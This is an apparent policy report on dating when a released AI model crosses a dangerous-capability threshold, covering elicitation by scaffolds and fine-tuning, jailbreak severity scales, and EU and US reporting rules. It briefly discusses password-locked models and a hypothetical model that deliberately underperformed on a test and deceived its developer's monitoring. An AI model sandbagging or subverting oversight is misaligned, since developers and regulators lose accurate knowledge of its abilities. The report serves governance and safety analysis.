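The best evidence for the distinction comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication before fine-tuning it cut the information it needed to learn the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. A model that already had the ability learned less from each further example than from the one before, while a model that lacked it absorbed more per example at first, as it assembled the parts of the skill. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and finds the distinction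 across several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

EDL has limits as a test for regulators. It depends on the training method, so regulators can compare two results only if both used the same method. It covers fine-tuning on worked examples but not yet reinforcement learning. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the required answer format. Donoway and colleagues add that EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve but doesn't show how the model improves them.

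### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model receives a reward for each right answer but no worked solutions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether this training gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes existing ones appear more often.

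The researchers compared models before and after the training by giving each one many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but a test with one attempt would usually record a failure.

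The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on all the maths benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent but didn't teach new ways of reasoning, and that it reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

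A model given many attempts can reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest maths questions. On one benchmark, the original model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Luck is even less likely in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. The researchers concede that a random generator would eventually solve anything given an astronomical number of attempts, but 128 or 1,024 attempts is a practical number.

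Other researchers disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work claiming that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. If a model can do two steps separately but never together, it is unclear whether combining them counts as a new ability.

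The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) credits a model with an ability only above a minimum success rate, to separate problems the model solves reliably from those it occasionally solves by luck. Training that raises a success rate from 1% to 60% may well have added an ability by that standard, but by Yue and colleagues' standard it revealed one the model already had.

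For dangerous abilities, the right standard depends on how much time and effort a failed attempt takes. A 1% success rate is useful to an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked, because they can run 128 attempts and keep the one that succeeds. The same rate isn't useful if each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The factual question is whether training can enable a model to solve problems that it would never have solved in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found little sign of this, but they tested methods and mostly small models from early 2025, and they think longer training or better exploration might change the result.

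They found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, clearly taught models something new. The distilled models could solve problems that the originals couldn't, even with many attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues also used a stronger model's solutions, but only a handful were needed to unlock an existing ability. Knowing where the examples came from therefore isn't enough to tell whether they taught the model a new ability or revealed one it already had.

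### Three checks for a late-found ability

These results suggest three questions to ask when somebody gets a released model over a threshold:

1. How little data or computing power did the change need?
2. Does the added material itself contain the ability?
3. Would the same addition do as much for a weaker model?

If a model needs very little added material to show an ability, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. This evidence can mislead, though, because even a short document could contain one decisive secret that the model lacked. Needing a lot of material is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, since the password-locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to show something they already knew.

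The tester can check whether the material contains the ability by reading it and then giving the model tasks that the material doesn't cover. Planting an error in the material, as with the dictionary, shows whether the model relies on it. Fine-tuning data is harder to check, because worked examples can both bring out a method the model already had and add details it lacked.

The comparison with a weaker model works for fine-tuning data as well as for scaffolds, and it helps when nobody can judge the material by reading it. The tester should compare final scores, not gains, because a weak model often has more room to improve. A high score from the weaker model suggests that the ability came from the addition, unless that model already had the ability too. A low score is less conclusive than it looks, because the weaker model may have been unable to follow the scaffold's instructions. The most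 informative comparison would be with a model of similar general skill that lacks the relevant knowledge, as in the multiplication experiment, but testers will rarely have one.

The checks give different results in the invented case depending on what the laboratory added. In each version below, the released model scored 31% without the addition and 58% with it. All figures are invented.

| Addition | Amount of training | Contains solutions to similar tasks? | Weaker model's score with it | Main source of the ability |
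|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold with a command line, notes and restarts | None | No | 6% | Released model |
| Scaffold with a library of ready-made attacks | None | Yes | 51% | Scaffold |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples of using a command line | Very small | No | 7% | Released model |
| Fine-tuning on 500 worked attacks | Small | Partly | 24% | Both |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 worked attacks | Large | Yes | 48% | Fine-tuning data |

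If the July scaffold gave the model only a command line, notes and restarts, the model already had the ability when the developer tested it in February. The developer's 31% result was accurate for that test but a poor estimate of what the model could do. If the scaffold included a library of attacks, the estimate may have been about right.

If fine-tuning replaces the scaffold, an altered copy scores 58%, not the released model, and the copy's score is evidence about the original. That evidence is strong if the copy was trained on 40 examples of how to use a command line, but weak if it was trained on 50,000 worked attacks, because that much training could have taught the skill to many models. The case of 500 worked attacks has no clear answer, because the model knew enough to learn quickly from them, but they also supplied something it lacked.

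Biological models can raise the same problem in a more serious form. Suppose a developer leaves data on dangerous organisms out of a model's training so that the model will perform badly on them. Someone later fine-tunes the released model on the missing data, and it then performs well. The added data may be tiny compared with the original training set, which suggests that the model nearly had the ability already. But the fine-tuning also supplied exactly the data the developer left out, so it may have taught the model the ability. Training a new model on the missing data alone provides a useful comparison. If that model performs badly, the released one must have contributed general knowledge of biology that the fine-tuning could build on.

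In this case, the developer's test could be correct, because the released model may have been unable to do the task with any prompt or scaffold. In that case it didn't have the ability all along, though it did have most of what the ability required. The protection from leaving out the data depended entirely on how hard it was for someone to put the data back.

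## On what date was the threshold crossed?

Even if the hypothetical model already had the ability in February, it may not have crossed the threshold by then, because people may mean different things by a crossing. They may mean that someone could get the model over the threshold with enough effort, that a certain kind of user can now do so, that somebody has done so, or that the developer has accepted the result.

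### Four candidate dates

As before, s(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation effort e. Let θ be the threshold, which is 50% in the invented case, and let B be the most effort a given actor can apply.

| Candidate date | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The day the weights became final, provided that some possible e gives s(m, e) ≥ θ | 10 January |
| Within reach of a stated actor | The first day on which some known e costing at most B gives s(m, e) ≥ θ | Depends on B |
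| First demonstration | The first day on which somebody runs the model and observes s(m, e) ≥ θ | 3 September |
| Formal determination | The day the developer concludes that the model has reached θ | 1 October |

The case for dating the crossing to the end of training is that everything that changed afterwards was outside the weights. A developer can't postpone this date by testing less, and the date is the same whoever finds the ability. But with no limit on e, nobody can confirm that the model had crossed the threshold by then until somebody gets it to show the ability, and nobody can ever rule it out. Training may also not have a single end. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers testing a model before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release in case further training has improved it. Each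 of those versions could have its own crossing date.

The date on which an actor could first reach the threshold best fits the purpose of having one. Developers set thresholds because people might use a model to do harm, and nobody can use a method that doesn't exist yet or that they can't afford. The weakness of this date is that somebody has to estimate what the actor could have done.

Dating the crossing by the first demonstration requires no such estimate. The laboratory's logs for 3 September record the model, the scaffold and the score. However, the date depends on who happens to test the model and when. If the laboratory had been busy until November, the crossing would have been dated to November, even though the model and the danger were the same. If a criminal had scored 58% in July and told no one, that would have been the first demonstration, and the published date would be wrong.

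The argument for using the date of the developer's formal determination is that one test result seldom shows whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to decide on the combined evidence of several cyber tests, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Many thresholds also use words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and no score can settle whether those words apply. If a threshold refers to "meaningful" help for a low-skilled attacker, there may be no exact date of crossing until somebody judges whether the help is meaningful. But using the determination date lets the developer control the date and delay it by deliberating for longer.

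The four dates usually fall in the order shown in the table. However, a rich laboratory may demonstrate an ability that ordinary criminals still can't afford to use, and a developer may declare a crossing as a precaution before anyone has demonstrated the ability.

### What a given actor can get from the model

According to Goemans and colleagues, the absolute limit of a model's abilities is becoming harder to find, so developers are moving from measuring what a model can do to measuring what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

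This change replaces a single crossing date with a separate date for each kind of actor. Adding some invented costs to the example shows how. Nobody tried the larger token budget in February.

| Method | Available from | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's February set-up | 1 March | $5 | 31% |
| The same set-up with 60 times as many tokens | 1 March | $300 | 52% |
| The July scaffold | 20 July | $15 | 58% |

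An actor who can spend $20 a task could first get the model over 50% on 20 July. An actor who can spend $500 could have done it on 1 March, the day of release, by buying more tokens. For an actor with only $10, the model was still below the threshold in October, though a price cut alone could take it over. The $500 case is realistic. It uses sixty times as many tokens, which is about six doublings, so the gain is roughly 3.6 points per doubling, close to what AISI measured on its own cyber tasks.

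The developer's threshold was a score of 50% and specified no budget, so both 1 March and 20 July fit its wording. Real companies' thresholds are often more specific about who uses the model than about how much effort they spend. In a list the Frontier Model Forum compiled in January 2026, Amazon's cyber threshold concerned a moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The higher of OpenAI's two thresholds covered a "tool-augmented" model, so what the model can do with tools counts. Neither definition, as listed, specified a sum of money or a number of tokens.

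Money is also a crude measure of an actor's resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harm as becoming feasible once an actor has enough resources, including expertise, equipment, materials and access. The actor may already have some of these, and a model can supply some of the others. The same model may therefore make a harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory years before it does so for a novice.

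The date also depends on which ability the threshold measures. CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. But in a trial of multistage work in a real laboratory, with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many finished. In 2025, models may already have passed a threshold for helping novices write a workable plan, but the trial gives no sign that they had passed one for helping novices carry it out. CSIS wants American agencies to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model, which would give evidence for several crossing dates at once.

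It is also hard to say which methods count as "known". The people who wrote the July scaffold had it before 20 July, and a well-staffed intelligence service might have written its own in April. For such a group, the relevant methods include whatever it could develop in the time available, so the new question needs its time limit. With a limit, the developer's test result becomes a claim that can prove true or false. Suppose the developer had claimed in February that nobody with $20 a task would get the model over 50% within three months of release. As far as anyone knows, that claim would have been true, since the three months ended on 1 June. A six-month claim would have been false from 20 July, more than six weeks before the laboratory ran the test.

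A claim can also expire while the danger remains. After 1 June the three-month claim no longer covered the model, but people could still use the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest reassessing released models when new techniques appear. Even with reassessment, the crossing date for a stated actor is provisional, because somebody may later find that a cheaper method was available earlier.

### Thresholds that move

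So far θ has stayed at 50%. Many developers instead define dangerous ability relative to what attackers can already do, which changes as other tools improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a baseline fixed at a past date with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is available now. In June 2025, Anthropic compared its models, before counting safeguards, with what was possible in 2023. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared theirs with existing tools.

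A model crosses a relative threshold when the best score the stated actor can get with it is at least a required number of points above the best that actor can get without it on the same day. Suppose the developer set the threshold at 50% because attackers could already reach 10% in February and it regarded a gain of 40 points as dangerous. By September, other released models reach 25% with the new scaffold. The laboratory's 58% is 48 points above the February baseline but only 33 above the September baseline, so the model has crossed the threshold only if the February baseline is used.

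A public scaffold can raise both scores in this subtraction, because people can use it with rival models too. The order of events also matters. If the rival models had reached only 15% when the scaffold appeared, the gain in July was 43 points. The model would then have crossed the threshold in July and dropped back below it before the laboratory tested the model.

Other thresholds depend on how quickly defenders can act. One of Meta's, as listed in January 2026, concerned the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them. A model could fall below that threshold because defenders got faster, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

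Anthropic has built a moving baseline into its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it released in July 2026 when it restored worldwide access to its model Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with it on the rubric. The scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

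- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it works for,
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack,
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Raters add up the scores to get a level, which they may then raise but not lower. If the technique takes attackers no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets level 4, and a harmless database exercise from common tutorials gets level 0.

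Anthropic illustrates the baseline with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real and serious flaw in widely used logging software. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have scored as severe then. Today a jailbreak that produces the same behavior scores 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a similar rating framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework's baseline also moves, so a zero in 2026 may mean something different from a zero in 2028. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework's top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. A developer that has underestimated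 what the model can do without safeguards would therefore have the wrong reference point.

Both scales rate safeguard bypasses, and neither the company nor the Forum offers them as a way to date a crossing. Applying the same comparison to abilities found late would have an awkward result. The longer an ability stays hidden, the more likely other tools are to have caught up by the time somebody finds it. If assessors compare it only with the tools available at that time, it may never count as a crossing, even if criminals had been using it for a year.

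There is a good argument for accepting this, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from the model, and blocking that help may hurt defenders. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many other models can already find. But the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total becomes large, though no single addition reaches the threshold. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which safeguards to build today, but it is a poor way to establish what had happened by a past date. For that, an assessor should compare the ability with the tools that were available on the day it came within reach.

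### Matching the date to the purpose

A date can trigger safeguards only if somebody can notice it. Nobody noticed anything on 10 January. On 20 July the developer could have seen that a new scaffold was public, which was a reason to test again but not yet to restrict the model. From 10 September it knew of a repeated result of 58%. Waiting for the formal determination would have left the model unrestricted for another three weeks, while acting on every outside claim would cause many false alarms. The developer should probably respond to a credible report with minor, reversible steps, such as closer monitoring or lower usage limits, and save more disruptive ones until it has reproduced the result. This is consistent with the tiered thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum finds in several companies' policies, which require some action well before the risk becomes intolerable.

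Fault depends on what the developer could have known when it acted, so backdating the crossing to the end of training can be unfair. Suppose a rule forbids the release of a model that has crossed the threshold unless stronger safeguards are in place. If the crossing is dated to 10 January, when training ended, the release on 1 March broke the rule. But if the threshold concerns what users can do with $20 a task, no test in February could have revealed the crossing, because the method they needed didn't exist yet. The developer could have avoided the breach only by withholding the model or adding safeguards that its test results didn't justify. Any developer could be put in breach this way, even years after a release, by someone else's invention of a new method.

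The answer is different if the threshold specifies users who can spend $500 a task, even though the model's weights and score are the same. In February, the developer could have bought the extra tokens for $300 a task and seen 52%. It tested with $5, so the release was an avoidable mistake.

Some may still think that the developer should pay for any harm, since it profits from the model and can insure against the loss. A law can require that by making the developer liable whether or not it was careless, without mislabelling the release as a breach. The developer can also be at fault for what it does after release. If a careful developer would have tried the July scaffold within a month, this one should have known about the crossing by about 20 August, two weeks before the laboratory did.

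People who track the pace of progress need to separate better models from better elicitation. If they date the ability to 3 September, their chart shows progress in September, when no model had changed. Dating it to the end of training avoids this, but they then have to revise the chart whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold. Unequal testing budgets also distort the chart. UK AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on its practice networks with up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still rising at that limit. It ran two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, with no more than 10 million. Some of the gap between old and new models on such a chart may come from the larger budget, and the older models might have reached some milestones earlier than the chart shows.

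Two series would avoid this confusion. The first would show each model's score under the same scaffold and token budget, dated by the model's release. The second would show the best result a specified actor could get on each day from any available model. In the invented case, the July scaffold leaves the first series unchanged and raises the second on 20 July, unless another model was already doing better.

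Whether a gain was unexpected depends on what somebody predicted beforehand. On the view that the model crossed the threshold at the end of training, there was no later gain, only the discovery of an ability it already had. The useful comparison is between a written forecast and what the stated actor could do by the end of the forecast period. If the developer had written in February that later elicitation might add at most 15 points by September, the 27-point gain was unexpected. If it had allowed for 30 points, the gain was expected, even though it took the model over the threshold. Whether a gain was expected therefore doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

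Goemans and colleagues think forecasting the gains from extra compute is more promising than forecasting the gains from scaffolds, because scores rise fairly regularly with compute. By that standard, the 52% from a larger token budget should have surprised the developer less than the 58% from the July scaffold. The developer could have estimated the 52% from a few runs with smaller token budgets.

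### Recording when it was true and when people knew

No single date serves all these purposes. Some databases handle a similar problem by storing both a valid time, when a fact holds in the world, and a transaction time, when the database records it. Suppose a customer moves house on 1 June and tells the bank on 20 June. The bank records that the new address applies from 1 June and that it learned of the move on 20 June. A letter sent to the old address on 10 June went to the wrong place, but the clerk who sent it made no mistake. When the bank adds a correction, it keeps the old entry.

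A record of the hypothetical case could work the same way, with a column for whose knowledge each entry describes. In this case, the specified actor can spend $20 per task, and a result holds from the first day both the model and the method existed.

| Learned on | Learned by | Finding | Holds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Developer | The model scores 31% with the February set-up | 15 February |
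| 3 September | Laboratory | The model scores 58% with the July scaffold | 20 July |
| 10 September | Developer | The laboratory reports 58% with the July scaffold | 20 July |
| 1 October | Developer | The stated actor can get the model over the threshold | 20 July |

A record with both dates can backdate the crossing without misstating what anyone knew at the time. On 1 March the developer had only the 31% result, so the release was consistent with its evidence. People with $20 a task could have used the ability from 20 July, but the developer first heard of it on 10 September, 52 days later. A record with a single crossing date would omit either the start or the end of that period.

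The developer can also update the two-date record after later discoveries. If somebody tries the larger token budget next year and gets 52%, the developer can add an entry, effective from 1 March, for actors who can spend $500 a task, and leave the entry for actors with $20 unchanged. For a relative threshold, each entry would also need the date of the tools used for comparison. An assessor could then record that the ability to find Log4Shell was severe in 2021 but adds nothing to the tools available today.

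A developer could read the laboratory's message on 10 September but log it in the record on 24 September, so the date on the message is better evidence than the developer's own entry. The people who keep the record also have to choose the actor and the budget before a disputed result arrives. Otherwise, each side will pick the budget that gives the date it prefers.

The record is least helpful on what a party should have known, because nobody logs a test they didn't run. If the developer never tried the July scaffold, its August log is empty, as it would be if the scaffold had never appeared. A regulator or court would have to decide afterwards how soon a careful developer would have run that test.

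## What starts the notification clock under current AI laws?

Current laws often don't require developers to report a dangerous ability discovered after release, in which case no notification clock starts. In the invented case, a released model scored 58% on an outside laboratory's test tasks, and the test harmed nobody. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents, but a test score usually isn't an incident. EU law also has an incident rule. In addition, developers must notify the European Commission of models as capable as the most advanced ones, and developers that have signed a voluntary code must keep their safety reports up to date.

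The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so suppose the invented case happens that year. Suppose also that the developer offers the model in the EU and all three states and has signed the EU code.

### Notifying the EU of a very capable model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* reproduce the rules as they stood on 27 July 2026. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took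 more than 10²⁵ operations.

The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission without delay and no later than two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Of the laws in these four jurisdictions, only this one clearly ties a fixed deadline to what a model can do.

For most large models, a late discovery changes nothing under Article 52, because training compute has already triggered the notice. The invented model finished training on 10 January. If it had passed 10²⁵ operations by then, the notice was due by 24 January at the latest. It was probably due earlier, because the developer would have known in advance how much compute it planned to use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of another part of the preamble, gives this kind of planning as the reason the "becomes known" wording matters for compute.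 Article 52 sets no second deadline for a developer that later learns its model is more dangerous than it thought.

When notifying the Commission, a provider can also argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. Suppose the developer had based that argument on early test results and the Commission had accepted it. The September result would undermine the argument, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the developer to correct it. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

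### When a smaller model turns out to be very capable

Late discovery matters more for a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. The presumption doesn't cover such a model, so the provider's duty to notify depends on the model's actual abilities. Suppose the invented model is one of these and its September result puts it level with the most advanced models.

Read literally, Article 52 could put a provider in breach before it had any evidence that it had to notify, because the words "is met" don't mention knowledge. If the model had the ability when training ended, the requirement was met on 10 January and the notice was due on 24 January, more than seven months before anybody could have known. The words "becomes known that it will be met" do require knowledge, but only of something still to come. They fit a developer planning a training run, not one that learns in September that its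 model met the requirement in January.

To avoid this result, a developer could point out that Article 51 refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and argue that the requirement is met only once a proper evaluation has shown the ability. The notice would then be due on 17 September if the laboratory's test counts, or on 8 October if only the developer's own test does. However, a developer could then postpone the notice by not testing, and the phrase may only describe how somebody should assess a model.

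The other reading is that "becomes known" also covers a requirement the model has already met. The clock would then start with the laboratory's message on 10 September, and the notice would be due on 24 September. This is probably the most sensible reading, because it gives the provider two weeks from when it could act. But it stretches the wording, and neither article settles the question.

It may also be unclear whether the model meets the requirement. The developer's threshold was 50% on its own cyber tasks, but the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and rivals could overtake a model before anyone discovers that it was once among them. Suppose the best rival scored 45% in March and, with the July scaffold, 80% in September. The invented model's 58% would beat the March score but fall well short of the September one, and Article 51 doesn't specify which date to use.

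Later elicitation can't push a model over the compute threshold either. Recital 111 counts the computation used to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It doesn't list the tokens users use after release, even if those tokens greatly raise the model's score.

The European Commission can take scaffolds into account when it designates a model itself. In a Q&A, it accepts that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. Its help desk for the Act adds that a model's use of tools can be decisive for designation. In the invented case, the Commission could designate the model after learning of the laboratory's result, including through an alert from its scientific panel. But the two-week deadline applies only to models that meet the high-impact test, so a provider has no deadline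 for reporting that its model might warrant designation.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act, appears not to have changed these rules. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such labels. The help desk's list of the original proposals includes no change to Article 55, the Act's incident rule for the most advanced models.

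### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers events that lead, directly or indirectly, to:

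- death or serious damage to health,
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a violation of EU duties that protect fundamental rights,
- serious damage to property or the environment.

The laboratory's test led to none of these, so the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement,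 and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

Suppose criminals had used the July scaffold to cause lasting damage to a power network on 12 August, and the developer had learned on 16 August that its model was involved. The developer would have had to report the incident by 18 August, more than two weeks before the laboratory's test. This first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The root-cause analysis can follow in updates at least every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The AI Office might therefore learn of the attack well before it learned that the developer had underestimated the model.

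The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but it may be a reason to update other documents, and the report of any related incident should include data on it. The laboratory's test probably wasn't a near miss if it ran on isolated practice systems, because it couldn't have led to a serious incident.

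### Updating a safety report under the EU code

The Code's rules on Model Reports fit the invented case better. A company that signs the Code prepares a Model Report before release, describing its tests and explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. Discovering a dangerous ability can be enough to require an update, even if nobody has been harmed.

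The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists examples of such grounds. One is a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances (roughly, what its tools, computing power and setting allow it to do), such as from additional tools or more inference compute. Another is a development that materially improves evaluation methods or suggests for other reasons that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The Code therefore names greater inference compute directly and covers new elicitation methods in slightly more general terms.

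The laboratory's 10 September message almost certainly gave the developer grounds for an update. The scaffold's publication on 20 July may already have done so, if it was a large enough advance on earlier methods. A single new scaffold with no results on this model would be weaker grounds, but still a good reason to run a test.

Under the Code, the company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it, with no fixed number of days. It should then give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, which means getting the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If the company confirmed its update on Friday 1 October 2027, the AI Office should receive it by 8 October. The company could delay by up to fifteen more business days, until 29 October, if it sent an interim report without delay and the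 AI Office considered it to be acting in good faith.

The five-day limit is therefore strict, but it starts only when the company chooses to confirm. A company that spent two months getting approval could meet the limit and still have taken an unreasonable time overall. A company that deliberately changes its own model faces a stricter rule and must complete the assessment and the update before offering the changed version. That rule doesn't apply when someone else builds a scaffold around the model.

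If the developer had followed the Code carefully, a regular reporting deadline would probably have led it to find the ability before the laboratory did. A company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. The invented model came out on 1 March, so an update was due by 1 September, two days before the laboratory's result. Each update must draw on a full new risk assessment, with elicitation at least as good as that of the attackers the company is worried about. By the September deadline, the July scaffold had been public for six weeks.

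The developer could skip that update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances hadn't changed. It might argue that they hadn't, because the weights were the same and the ability, if real, had been there since January. That argument is weak, because the Code gives additional tools and more inference compute as examples of changes in capabilities or affordances. The Code also exempts a company that will release a more capable model within a month, so an older model could stay in use without an updated report.

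### Incident reports in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all require developers of "frontier models" to report critical safety incidents. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and New York's definition also depends on training compute. A model trained with less compute doesn't become a frontier model if it turns out to be dangerous.

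California's law, SB 53, counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury,
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

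A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack serious enough to require a report within two days in Europe could therefore fall below California's reporting threshold.

The laboratory's 58% result isn't among the four events on California's list. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that, more broadly, the law doesn't require companies to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A developer that knows its released model is dangerous therefore doesn't have to file an incident report with California until the danger leads to one of the four events.

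Deception is the only event on the list that doesn't require actual harm. Suppose the invented model scored 31% in February because it deliberately underperformed, and the developer discovered this in September. A cyber test isn't designed to provoke deception, so the developer might have to report the incident if the deception had subverted its monitoring and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be reporting the deception, but the report would probably reveal the ability too.

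New York considered broader wording in the first version of its RAISE Act, which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as requiring reports of events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A repeated score of 58% arguably fits that summary, but the full definition was narrower. If no harm had occurred, it covered only particular kinds of events, such as theft of the model's weights or a critical failure of controls.

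Lawmakers then replaced that version. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized". If New York's definition of an incident follows California's, the laboratory's result isn't reportable in New York either.

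Illinois's SB 315 is less clear. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists as reportable any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk. Read literally, that could include the laboratory's result if a test counts as an incident. But similar wording in California applies only to models that deceive their developers, and the law firm may have shortened a longer clause. Illinois probably doesn't require developers to report a finding alone, but they should check the exact definition.

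When something reportable does happen, the laws give different deadlines and recipients.

| State | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
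| Illinois | Learns of the incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

The California wording is in the legal database Counsel Stack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York details. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the Illinois deadline and recipients, and the word "learning" comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. California and Illinois also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

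The Illinois rules could change in practice without a new state law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315 requires the state agency to list federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and that complying with them could then satisfy the state's rules.

A developer may also disclose a late-found ability through a separate periodic report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a duty on large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. If the developer in the invented case used its model internally and reassessed it in September, the next summary might mention the result. The duty doesn't cover risks from customers' use, the main source of danger in this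 case.

### The invented case under each rule

The table applies each rule to the original dates. The rows for a smaller model assume that it was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations and that its 58% result meets the high-impact test. California's law would not cover a model that small.

| Rule | Starting event | Start date | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice, model above 10²⁵ operations | Training compute passes the line | 10 January at the latest | 24 January at the latest |
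| EU notice, smaller model, literal reading | Training ends | 10 January | 24 January |
| EU notice, smaller model, if any proper evaluation counts | Laboratory gets 58% | 3 September | 17 September |
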